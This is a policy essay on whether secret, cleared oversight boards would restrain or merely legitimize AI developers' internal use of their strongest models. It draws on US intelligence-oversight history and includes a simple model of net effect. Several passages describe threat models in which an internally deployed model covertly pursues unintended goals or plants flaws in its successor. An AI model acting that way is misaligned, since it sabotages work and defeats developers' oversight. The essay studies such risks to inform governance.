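# Whether Confidential Oversight Would Check Internal AI Deployment or Legitimize It

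## Secret use of AI inside its developers, and the idea of cleared overseers

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside the company for work such as coding or research, whether or not the model ever goes on sale. Developers usually use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some future models in-house permanently.

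Several writers on AI policy want outsiders to review this use under an arrangement called confidential oversight here, in which the reviewers would see secret material but could not publish what they learned. The reviewers form a cleared body, so called because its members are authorized to see classified or proprietary information. American courts and committees have reviewed spying in roughly this way since the 1970s.

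### A model at work where nobody outside can see it

Suppose a developer uses a new model to help train its successor. The model reads the company's private code, writes a change, launches a training run to test it, studies the results and tries again. It may pass parts of the job to other AI systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists these as permissions that developers can give a model in-house but would never give a chatbot sold to customers. It adds that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which are built to comply with any request, because the refusals that protect the public get in the way of research.

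Internal use of AI is now ordinary practice. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a model worked on its own successor, it could plant a flaw that nobody was looking for.

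When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it from users' complaints, researchers' tests for weaknesses, journalists' reports of failures and competitors' analysis of the product. Internal deployment produces none of this evidence, and Kwon and Casper stress that outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. They also have no launch date or version number to ask about, since staff can retrain and reconnect an internal model continuously. This leaves regulators with a circular problem, because they must know that a system exists before they can demand the documents describing it. California and New York now require confidential summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify them in either state's law.

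A company that sells a model can lose customers if the model misbehaves, which gives it a commercial incentive to test carefully. Stix and colleagues note that this incentive is also weaker when only employees use the model.

### Reasons for secrecy

Some of the reasons for secrecy are hard to argue with. A frontier model may cost close to a billion dollars to train, and the product is a set of files that a spy could copy. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, adds that a foreign state wanting to lead rather than follow closely would have to steal the internal model before its release. The security record is not reassuring. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale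 for AI security, and the top level should hold off the world's best attackers. Google placed its Gemini 2.5 model at the second level.

Dangerous capabilities are another reason for secrecy. The ability to break into computer systems or help design a biological weapon appears first in internal models, and a detailed public account of how to elicit it would help people who want to misuse it. Governments also want time to prepare defences before such a model, or a copy of it, gets loose.

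Competition also discourages release, because a company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell that model to a rival. Stix and colleagues think some secrecy benefits the public, and they would give the public only a general outline of the safeguards on internal models, partly to avoid encouraging a race.

Developers also have reasons for secrecy that they are less likely to put in a policy paper. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that company leaders will hide their most advanced systems because they fear a public backlash and being shut down. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Its managers hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut its funding.

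A cleared body would help keep secrets from thieves and rivals. It would also keep a company's plans from a public that might object to them, and outsiders would struggle to tell these two uses of secrecy apart.

### How intelligence agencies are reviewed in secret

Four American institutions supply most of the precedent. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) rules on government requests to conduct surveillance. By its own account, it has 11 sitting federal judges, whom the Chief Justice picks for terms of up to seven years and who see top secret material. Usually only the government appears before the court, and the judges grant most of its requests. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022) quotes President Obama describing the worry that a judge in that position "only hears one side of the story". Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which requires the court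 to appoint a cleared outside expert, called an amicus, when a case raises a novel or significant point of law, unless the court finds that doing so would be inappropriate. Congress receives copies of the significant opinions. The executive branch, which is also the party before the court, reviews those opinions and decides what to declassify for the public.

The intelligence committees of the Senate and the House have a wider view but less say over any single operation. The law requires the President to keep them informed of intelligence activities. They hear mainly from agency officials, mostly in closed sessions. A committee must vote before publishing classified material, and the President can object to its publication.

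An inspector general audits an agency from inside it. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), inspectors general can demand records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from whistleblowers. At the Department of Defense, the inspector general reports findings to Congress twice a year, and a public version follows within 60 days, leaving out anything that would endanger national security.

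The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs and has access to classified information. It has the strongest duty to publish of the four. Its statute, 42 USC 2000ee (2024), requires it to report to the President and to congressional committees in unclassified form "to the greatest extent possible", with classified material in an annex. The reports must include the views of members who disagreed. The board must also list proposals that the government carried out against its advice. It can hold public hearings, but it cannot block a program.

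The board also proved easy to disable. In early 2025 President Trump removed two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, without giving a cause, which left the board without a quorum, as LeBlanc discussed in an interview with Just Security. A trial judge held the removals unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, let them stand while the case continued, reasoning that members "report to nobody except the President". The litigation was evidently still open in November 2026, when James (2026) urged the court to protect the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Copying the design for AI therefore raises the question of who could dismiss the overseers.

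### The proposals for AI

None of the AI proposals directly copies the FISC. Stix and colleagues drew mostly on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where regulators see a product before anyone sells it. Their proposal still looks a good deal like intelligence oversight.

In their scheme, a team of company staff tests a model before any internal use and reports the results to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which decides whether the company may use the model in-house, who may use it and for what. The board could consist of independent experts appointed by the company or, as the risks to national security grow, of officials from selected government agencies. The board would pass on "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and the company's safety work on it, to staff with access and to the relevant agencies. In high-stakes cases the agencies could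 "vet and veto" decisions. Outside testers would sign non-disclosure agreements and might have to work on the company's premises to prevent leaks.

The scheme is voluntary and leaves the company with much of the control. Stix and colleagues recognize this problem and warn that an external board's effectiveness depends on its authority and its protection from dismissal. They point to what happened to OpenAI's previous board, which fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and saw him reinstated within a week.

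Hastings-Woodhouse considers a different situation, in which the US government has brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work) into a single government project. She takes no position on whether it should. Her board would be stronger than the one in *AI Behind Closed Doors* because Congress would give it legal power to refuse approval. Before the project trained a large model, used it internally or widened its access to systems and data, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the step is safe. The board would then vote, and approval would require more than a bare majority. Board members would have the same access to data centers, information and people as on-site contractors have.

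Her main models are nuclear oversight agencies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees weapons plants, has up to five expert members whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. The Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them, so her model for binding power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors.

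Other parts of her plan borrow more directly from intelligence practice. She suggests a special inspector general for the project, with technical staff, whose reports could reach the public in redacted form. She would also adapt CRITIC, an alert system dating from 1959 that carries urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Her version would send an alert when a model showed a dangerous capability.

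Staffing may be the difficult part. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and she would recruit from the few organisations that specialise in it. One of her candidates, the testing group METR, has already evaluated models on commission for OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't prove bias, but it suggests that qualified overseers are few and already acquainted with the companies they would oversee.

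### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues that the secrecy itself is the danger. He guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it exists. He expects companies to lengthen that gap once their models can do the research, because fewer people will need to know. A few dozen employees would then have to find out whether the newest system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss.

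He expects the White House to know about the secret project because that protects the company. A President who first learns of it from a whistleblower may shut it down, but if the company has already briefed the President and asked for help against Chinese spies, the whistleblower looks like a traitor. The officials would bring in few outside experts, since each one could leak.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI system that is far more capable than people and has goals its makers did not intend, while the small group in charge believes it is safe. If the group happened to be right, its members would still hold power over everyone else that nobody had granted them.

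He proposes public remedies. Once models passed a set score on agreed tests, companies would publish the best results of their internal systems, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those systems, and post a safety case that anyone, including their own staff, could comment on. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, though more people would take part in the debate.

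The obvious objection is that openness helps competitors. Kokotajlo used to hold that view, but gave it up because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He adds that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, security staff at the major labs have told him they assume that the Chinese Communist Party is already inside their systems. This is decent evidence about China, but weaker evidence about other American companies, which probably spy on one another less well and which a published list of internal results could really help.

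A cleared body would answer part of Kokotajlo's complaint by bringing in a few people who did not work for the company and, if Congress protected them from dismissal, did not depend on the President either. It would do little about how few people are involved, since a five-member board with a technical staff is far smaller than a community of ten thousand researchers. It could also give the small group in charge something that Kokotajlo's scenario lacks, the ability to tell Congress, reporters and its own worried employees that independent experts had looked and had not objected. It is therefore unclear whether such a body would restrain internal deployment or mainly make it acceptable.

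## What it means to check a deployment and what it means to legitimize one

Suppose a developer plans to let a new model launch training runs without first asking a person, and a body with security clearance reviews the plan. The review might change what the company does, how people outside the company feel about it, or both. Reviewers can make a plan safer without anyone outside the company hearing of it, and a review that changes nothing can still reassure a worried senator.

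### How oversight checks a deployment

Oversight acts as a check when it deters, detects or corrects a harmful deployment. Deterrence means the company drops the plan or adds safeguards before reviewers see anything, because it expects awkward questions. Detection means reviewers find a problem the company missed or hid. Correction means someone with power over the deployment changes or stops it.

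Detecting a problem protects people only if someone acts on the finding. The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal could refuse approval, whereas the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can only advise people who have that power. Deterrence depends on the company believing that reviewers would find a problem and that someone would act on it. It is an empirical question whether companies would keep believing this if every finding stayed private.

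Reviewers also need direct access to the evidence. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on earlier work to argue that auditors of frontier systems need a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its training data and its evaluation logs. The paper models AI vendors, their business customers and regulators as players in a game. Companies in the game settle into "proxy compliance" when a visible signal of safety costs less than a real fix and regulators can punish only what they can verify. If a cleared body read only a company's own write-ups, the company would likewise improve the write-ups instead of fixing safety problems.

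### How a review makes outsiders accept a deployment

A review legitimizes a deployment when it makes outsiders accept the deployment, whether or not it gives them good reason to. The idea comes from the sociology of organizations. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) gave the field its usual definition, that an organization is legitimate when people generally perceive or assume that its actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of their society.

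*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a survey that Suchman co-wrote, distinguishes organizations that somebody has recently and deliberately judged to be "proper" from "accepted" ones, which people take for granted. Its example is an old food company. Shoppers never think about whether it is safe, while government inspectors examine it regularly. The inspections help explain the shoppers' attitude, since people often accept an organization without examining it themselves because an influential body, such as a state agency, has vouched for it.

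Relying on inspectors is usually a good arrangement, and few people would want to test their own milk. But if the inspectors miss something, some shoppers will fall ill, and that alerts the others. Outsiders get almost no such signal about a model that only employees use.

Acceptance also discourages questions. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, argued that an organization that adopts the structures its society expects gains an account of itself that "protects the organization from having its conduct questioned". This protection gives rise to the shield effect, the loss of public challenge that happens because people know a review took place. Public challenge here means pressure from legislators, courts, journalists, researchers, customers or staff that can change or stop a deployment. Legitimation concerns what people think, whereas the shield effect is their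 resulting failure to do things like hold a hearing or draft a bill. A review can reassure many people without causing a shield effect if none of them would have challenged the deployment anyway.

### Acceptance that the review earned

Max Weber, the German sociologist, treated power as legitimate when the people involved believe that it is. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, calls Weber's influence "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only belief, rulers can create it with good publicity, and Eastern Europe's communist governments fell in 1989 because of poor public relations. Beetham argues instead that power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs. He looks at whether the powerful follow established rules, whether beliefs they share with everyone else justify those rules, and whether the people under them have expressed consent through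 actions such as voting.

His test adapts well to oversight. Outsiders' acceptance of a deployment is earned if the review would justify that acceptance by their own standards, were they able to see what the reviewers examined, what they found and how the company responded. Otherwise it is unearned, even if the deployment turns out to be harmless.

By this standard, even a thorough review can get more acceptance than it deserves. Reviewers might test competently for theft and sabotage without asking whether a company should hold so much power, which is a large part of Kokotajlo's complaint. Consent is also a problem. Beetham observes that people in individualist societies let others consent for them only when those others explicitly act as their representatives. A congressional committee has some claim to that role, but a panel of experts picked by the company has very little.

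Beetham thought a social scientist could judge legitimacy from public evidence, without trying to read people's minds. Confidential oversight makes this harder because it keeps most of that evidence from the public. An outsider would have the same information whether the reviewers had spent six weeks with the model or an afternoon looking at slides.

### Acceptance that nobody earned

The best evidence that people credit a safeguard without examining it comes from American employment law. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and compliance offices. The Berkeley sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman called many of these structures symbolic, and her book *Working Law* describes corporate diversity programs as "little more than cosmetic compliance" (quoted in Hetzler's review). *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger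 and colleagues, found that such structures came to stand for compliance first inside companies and then in the courts.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how judges' deference to employers' compliance structures affected the people suing. Trained law students read a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded how each judge had treated 45 kinds of structure. A judge "deferred" by taking the mere existence of a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a woman alleged that her immediate supervisor had harassed her, but the company's policy told her to report harassment to that same supervisor. The court acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

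Employers won outright in 57% of the cases, and they were much more likely to win when the judge deferred. A judge who already favored the employer might have used the policy to justify the decision, and a statistical model can't fully rule that out. Still, the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to side more with employees. According to Krieger and colleagues' summary, the earlier study also found that judges deferred most in cases that depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent. Internal deployment is similarly hard to observe.

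Experiments support the same conclusion about ordinary people. *Presumed Fair*, by Kaiser, Major and colleagues, reports six experiments on members of groups that discrimination seldom hurts. In one, 245 white American adults read about an investment company. Half saw its diversity statement, and half saw a similar mission statement that did not mention diversity. Some then saw charts showing that the company had promoted 28% of its white employees and 10% of its minority employees. Everyone read a news story about a Black broker who was suing for discrimination. Across the six experiments, diversity structures made participants think a company was fairer, even when the evidence showed otherwise, and made them harsher towards people who complained of discrimination.

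Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, in *It's fair for us*, came closer to measuring a shield effect. In one experiment, women were less willing to support a sexism lawsuit against a company if it offered diversity training, even though its hiring had disadvantaged women.

These were quick judgments about companies that meant nothing to the participants, and the first group earned 25 cents each. A reporter or a Senate investigator has more time and more reason to doubt. But the structures in all of these studies belonged to the companies themselves, and an independent body with security clearances would presumably be more convincing than a diversity statement.

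### Why the same body can do both

In *The Audit Society* (1999), the accounting scholar Michael Power studied the spread of auditing through British public life and argued that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver. But he does not want to abolish them. He warned in The Independent that without strict outside oversight there are "strong tendencies towards fraud and waste", and complained that Britain had let a narrow idea of audit displace other kinds of accountability. In a passage from the book that Bogdanor quotes in *In checking, we trust*, Power worried that managerial accountability was supplementing, and perhaps displacing, accountability to voters.

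Software auditors have since run into a similar problem. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) uses the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. It cites New York City's law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit may meet the legal requirements without fully assessing bias.

Good reviewers legitimize deployments too, probably more effectively than bad ones. If a cleared body finds a serious flaw in March and makes the company fix it, then approves a worse plan in October, the company can truthfully point to what happened in March. A record of real checks makes every later approval more persuasive, including the mistaken ones. An oversight body almost certainly both checks and legitimizes, so the useful question is whether more harmful deployments go ahead with it than without it.

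### A simple model of the net effect

Let c be the share of harmful deployments that public challenge would stop if the oversight body did not exist. Let s be the share that the body stops by any route, including deployments that companies drop because they expect a review. Let k be the share of public challenge that continues once the body exists. If k is 1, there is no shield effect, and if k is 0, public challenge ends.

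Without the body, the share stopped is c. With it, the body stops s, and weakened public challenge stops a share ck of the remaining 1 − s. The body helps on balance if

s + (1 − s)ck > c

Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 − ck) > c(1 − k), so the condition is

s > c(1 − k) / (1 − ck)

Suppose c is 0.2 and k is 0.5, so that outsiders alone would stop 20 harmful deployments in 100 and the body's existence halves their effect. To do better than outsiders alone, the body has to stop more than 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11 in 100. If it stops 15, outsiders stop 8.5 of the other 85, for a total of 23.5. If it stops only 5, outsiders stop 9.5 of the other 95, for a total of 14.5, and the public would have been safer without the body.

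The table gives the share that the body must exceed for other values.

| Share public challenge would stop (c) | k = 0.9 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows c, s or k for internal AI deployment. The model also treats every harmful deployment as equally bad and leaves out harmless deployments that the body delays.

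Its most fragile assumption is that the body and the public catch problems independently. If the body caught only what outsiders would have caught anyway, it could at best do no net harm, because it would add no catches while the shield effect let other deployments through. If it caught only what outsiders could never see, the threshold would be c(1 − k), which is 0.10 instead of 0.11 in the worked example. So the body has to find some problems that outsiders would miss, but it need not specialize in them.

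The model also holds the number of harmful deployments fixed. In the earlier example, 76.5 go ahead with a body that stops 15 in 100, compared with 80 without it. If the cover of official approval led companies to attempt 5% more harmful deployments, about 80.3 would go ahead, slightly more than without the body.

### Choosing what to compare it with

Much of the dispute over confidential oversight is about the value of c, which depends on what would exist in the body's place. Someone who compares the body with present practice will set c low, because outsiders know so little about internal deployment that they can hardly object to it. With c at 0.02 and k at 0.5, the body needs to stop only about 1 harmful deployment in 100, which almost any competent reviewer would do.

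Someone who thinks legislators would otherwise have passed a strong transparency law will choose a higher number. If the law would have let outsiders stop 40 in 100, and the body's existence kept the law from passing, the body has to stop more than 25 in 100 when k is 0.5. Even that threshold is generous to the body, because it assumes that half of the law's effect survives. If no part of the bill passed and outsiders went back to stopping 2 in 100, k would be 0.05 and the threshold about 39.

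The law's chance of passing matters as much as its strength. Suppose it had a one-in-ten chance, and the body reduced that to zero. On average, outsiders would have stopped about 5.8 in 100 without the body and would stop 2 with it, so the body would need to stop only about 4 to make up the difference. Two people who agree completely about the reviewers' skill could still reach opposite verdicts if one thinks the law was nearly certain to pass and the other thinks it had almost no chance.

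The body could also make a public law more likely. Reviewers who found something alarming might persuade Congress to act without revealing the details. Then k would be above 1, and the body would help even if it never stopped a deployment itself.

### Three difficult cases

A body that never objects to anything can still be a check by deterrence if companies prepare more carefully because they know it will ask questions. In that case, s can be well above zero with no refusals, provided the preparation changes the deployment. Kaiser and colleagues describe a study that followed more than 700 American organizations over 30 years and found that most diversity structures made no difference to racial diversity among managers. Krieger and colleagues, citing the same research, note that structures with tangible goals did work when someone held the organization accountable for meeting them. Likewise,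 an AI company's preparation counts if it leads the company to give the model fewer permissions or fix a flaw, but not if it only produces a longer safety case.

A body that objects and is ignored has detected a problem without correcting it. Many corporate equal-opportunity offices were in this position because employers gave them no real authority. Confidentiality makes things worse, because outsiders who know that reviewers exist but not that they objected will probably assume they approved. In the model, s is then about zero and k is below 1, so the body does net harm wherever public challenge would have stopped anything. The result changes if the objection gets out. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board must report when the government goes ahead against its advice, which gives Congress and the press something to pursue. An objection that reached only a congressional committee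 could also lead to correction, if the committee chose to use its powers.

Finally, suppose that a body never announces its approvals. If nobody outside knew it existed, it could not reassure them, so k would be 1 and every harmful deployment it stopped would be a gain. That secrecy would be hard to maintain, because the people most likely to learn of the review are worried employees and officials, who are also among the few who know enough to challenge the deployment. More realistically, everyone would know about the body, and only its individual decisions would stay secret. People would then tend to assume that it had approved whatever the company was running. Participants in the experiments on diversity structures gave the company credit without needing a verdict on a particular decision, so keeping approvals quiet would probably do little to preserve public challenge.

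## The argument that quiet approval would shield developers from challenge

The argument against a cleared body doesn't require its members to be corrupt or lazy. It holds that even conscientious reviewers, working in secret, could cost the public more protection than they supplied. It has five premises:

1. The body will approve nearly every deployment that a developer brings to it.
2. Outsiders will learn that the body approved a deployment, while its reasons and doubts stay secret.
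3. Legislators, courts, journalists, customers and staff will take the approval as a reason to stop asking.
4. Some of the challenge lost in this way would have changed or stopped a harmful deployment.
5. The harmful deployments that the body itself corrects will not make up for that loss.

If all five premises are true, harmful deployments go ahead more often with the body than without it. The conclusion depends on the last four premises but could hold without the first, because a body that turned down one request in five could still do net harm if its approvals ended enough useful criticism.

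Legal scholars worked out most of this argument while writing about American surveillance. Margo Schlanger, a law professor at the University of Michigan, came closest to making the full argument in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014) and in a short preview for Just Security, *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*. Pildes (2013), in *Does Judicial Review of National-Security Policies Constrain or Enable the Government?*, made part of the argument but presented the effect as a benefit to the government. He reminded officials who dislike judges' involvement that courts also "legitimate" government actions, and that a favorable ruling weakens accusations of illegality.

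Neither was writing about AI developers, but others have made parts of the argument about AI. Kokotajlo predicts that once a company has briefed the President, a whistleblower will look like a traitor, and *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* describes audits that lend credibility to inadequate systems. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* views oversight more favorably. It proposes a board like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board for the AI that security agencies use, and lists "enhancing public trust" among the benefits. None of these writers argues that cleared reviewers would protect a developer's internal deployments from challenge. That step depends on an analogy with surveillance, which holds better for some premises than for others.

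### Why reviewers would approve nearly everything

Reviewers who depend on an applicant for their facts tend to adopt the applicant's view. Margulies (2021), in *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*, calls this regulatory capture and traces it to superior information and personal relationships. FISA, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, created the FISC in 1978. His early examples predate the court, when the attorney general was responsible for restraining J. Edgar Hoover's FBI. Successive attorneys general approved most or all of Hoover's surveillance requests, including one to wiretap Martin Luther King Jr. Margulies thinks the FISC can do better, but only if the FBI and the Justice Department give it accurate information, so the court still relies on the people it supervises.

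A cleared body would depend on the developer at least as heavily. Its members would need the company's engineers to explain a system that may have changed since their last meeting, and some of them would probably have worked with those engineers before.

The trouble with this premise is that an approval can follow a long dispute. When the government sought the FISC's yearly approval of a surveillance program in 2018, Judge James Boasberg found fault with the FBI's procedures. The government appealed and lost, and the FBI then changed the procedures to get approval. Lawfare reports that critics were still incensed at the approval because of the program's record of violations. To support the premise, critics would have to show that reviewers usually approve requests without changing them much. The approval rate alone can't show that, because it would count the 2018 case simply as an approval.

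### How approval gets out while doubts stay secret

Secrecy rules restrict reviewers more than developers. The existence of a confidential review is seldom secret, so a chief executive at a hostile hearing can mention that cleared experts reviewed the model, while a reviewer who had doubts would break a contract or the law by describing them.

Government officials made use of this imbalance in June 2013, after a newspaper published a secret FISC order that let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect the phone records of millions of Verizon customers. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, declassified a few facts that he thought would correct a misleading impression. He wrote in ODNI's *DNI Statement on Recent Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Information* (2013) that the FISC reviewed the program about every 90 days and that only specially trained staff could see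 the records. He did not mention that the court had found in 2009 that the NSA broke this training rule by sending search results to an email list of 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had the required training (Donohue, 2021, *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*).

For most of the FISC's history, the public knew the court existed but knew almost nothing about what its judges thought. Donohue counts more than 14,000 orders between 1978 and 2001, but only one opinion made public. By 2012, the public had seen six.

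By early 2021, however, the government had released 88 opinions and 288 orders, including many of the court's complaints about errors and misrepresentations. An overseer can evidently protect secrets and still let people read its reasoning years later. But nearly all of these releases came after the 2013 leak, and the executive branch, the applicant in these cases, controlled declassification. Even a duty to publish doesn't guarantee much disclosure. Just Security notes that critics, one of them a board member, faulted the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board for not seeking to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA program.

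This premise therefore holds for a body modeled on the FISC as it was originally designed. Congress could make it false by giving reviewers a right to publish their objections, but developers would have reason to lobby against that.

### The Supreme Court points to the FISC

The best evidence that official review discourages further questions comes from a lawsuit. Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without showing the FISC probable cause for each target. The FISC approves only the procedures for choosing targets and handling the results. Amnesty International and other groups sued on the day the President signed the law. The plaintiffs included lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers who regularly spoke to people abroad, and some said they now had to travel to meet their contacts in person. They couldn't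 prove that the government had listened to them, because the list of targets was secret.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because their injury was not "certainly impending". Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, thought the injury depended on a chain of guesses (Rinehart, 2014). The government would have to target one of the plaintiffs' contacts, use the challenged law rather than some other power, get the FISC's approval, succeed in the interception, and happen to catch a conversation with a plaintiff. The possibility that the FISC might refuse therefore counted against plaintiffs who wanted a different court to review the law.

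The Court also rejected a suggestion that the government tell a judge privately whether it had intercepted the plaintiffs' communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Surveillance and the Future of Standing to Sue Post-Clapper*, the Court reasoned that the plaintiffs had the burden of proof and that a terrorist could use such a procedure to find out whether the government was watching him.

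The plaintiffs warned that dismissal would put the surveillance beyond any meaningful judicial review. Alito replied that the FISC reviewed the program, communications companies could challenge the government's orders, and criminal defendants could contest surveillance evidence when prosecutors used it against them.

Two of these routes to a legal challenge had little practical effect at the time. According to Rinehart, no company had challenged an order under Section 702 by July 2013. The government had told the Court in its brief that it "must provide advance notice" to anyone facing evidence from this surveillance, and The Nation's *How the Government Misled the Supreme Court on Warrantless Wiretapping* points out that Alito repeated the assurance almost word for word. The Intercept (2014) reported that no criminal defendant had ever received such a notice.

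That left the FISC, whose judges had doubts of their own. Senator Ron Wyden's *Udall, Wyden, Heinrich Urge Solicitor General to Set Record Straight on Misrepresentations* (2013) reproduces a letter in which three members of the Senate Intelligence Committee described a secret FISC opinion from October 2011. The FISC had learned that the government was also collecting messages that merely mentioned a target's email address or similar identifier, which probably brought in tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, and it called this a circumvention of the "spirit" of the law. Sixteen months later the Supreme Court cited the FISC as a protection, and the senators wanted to know whether anyone had shown the justices that opinion.

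The Department of Justice (2013) replied that its brief had stated the law accurately, and that the collection of messages about targets was both classified and irrelevant to standing. By then it had reconsidered when it owed notice and had given notice in two criminal cases. The lawyer who had argued the plaintiffs' case answered in Just Security that the department was not obeying the law at the time it described it to the Court. He added that the department could have disclosed the collection in a sealed filing.

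Standing doctrine alone was probably enough to defeat the plaintiffs, since the majority applied a very strict test. But the FISC's existence helped Alito answer the most uncomfortable objection to the ruling, that nobody would ever be able to challenge the program in court. In a case decided by one vote, that may have affected the outcome, though nobody can show that it did.

### "All three branches" and the sealed letter

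Legislators and the public heard a similar reassurance four months later. Defending the phone-records program, Clapper wrote that "all three branches of the Government" had authorized it and that officials had "fully and repeatedly briefed" members of Congress. Two days later, in *DNI Statement on the Collection of Intelligence Pursuant to Section 702*, Clapper (2013) complained that reporters had not explained how extensively all three branches oversaw the NSA's programs. President Obama said that every member of Congress had been briefed on the phone records. In the same week, according to The Washington Times (2013), many lawmakers said they hadn't known the scope of the programs.

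Being briefed on a program also does not mean endorsing it. On July 17, 2003, officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on a different program, under which the NSA eavesdropped on Americans' international communications without going to the FISC. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand the same day, explaining that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that security rules kept him from consulting anyone who was. Media Matters (2006) quotes him as writing that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The reporter James Risen, whom EFF quotes, found no evidence that Cheney replied.

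Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, while President Bush was publicly defending the program (UPI, 2005). *Read Rockefeller's Letter*, a Lear Center commentary, says that Bush and Cheney were by then citing the briefings of congressional leaders as proof that they respected oversight. For more than two years, the senator's knowledge of the program had been useful to its defenders, while his objection had not been made public.

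The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned at the time and was "puzzled" by the letter. If Roberts was right, some of the fault lies with Rockefeller for not pressing his case, and less with the secrecy. But a cleared AI overseer would be in a similar position, able to complain only to the people who had arranged the briefing. The overseer would need unusual determination to get anywhere.

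Mentioning official review can also raise support among ordinary people. For *Government Surveillance* (2013), Pew Research Center asked 2,002 American adults in July 2013 whether they would favor a government program that collected communications data, varying the description at random. Adding the words "with court approval" raised support by 12 percentage points, while adding that the program was part of anti-terrorism efforts raised it by nine. Young and old people responded about equally, as did Republicans and Democrats.

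Even the most favorable wording in the same experiment won only 41% support, and opponents outnumbered supporters under every description. The "all three branches" defence didn't end the controversy in 2013, since lawsuits and new legislation followed. This is decent evidence against the strong version of the premise, that approval ends all questions. It bears less on a weaker version, because critics in 2013 had a leaked court order. While the program was secret, Congress renewed the law behind it in 2006 and 2011.

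There is less evidence that quiet approval would shield developers from challenge by customers and staff. Kokotajlo's worry about whistleblowers is a prediction, and customers who know nothing about an internal model would not be questioning it even without that approval.

### When compliance replaces judgment

Schlanger adds that review can discourage questions in a less obvious way, by changing what people ask. She argues that the NSA and its overseers constantly ask "Can we (legally) do X?" and seldom ask "Should we do X?" She attributes this to "intelligence legalism", a system made up of rules with the status of law, a court that enforces some of them, and many lawyers with power over decisions.

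Part of the problem is that compliance work absorbs nearly all the attention of the hundreds of people in the intelligence agencies who do it. Of the dozen or more offices doing compliance or civil liberties work, Schlanger found two that weighed whether a program was a good idea, and they were the newest and smallest. The rest of the problem is that critics feel they must open by accusing the government of breaking the law, and the discussion ends once someone refutes the accusation. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board declined to call Section 702 surveillance illegal in 2014, Schlanger writes, its report "found little traction".

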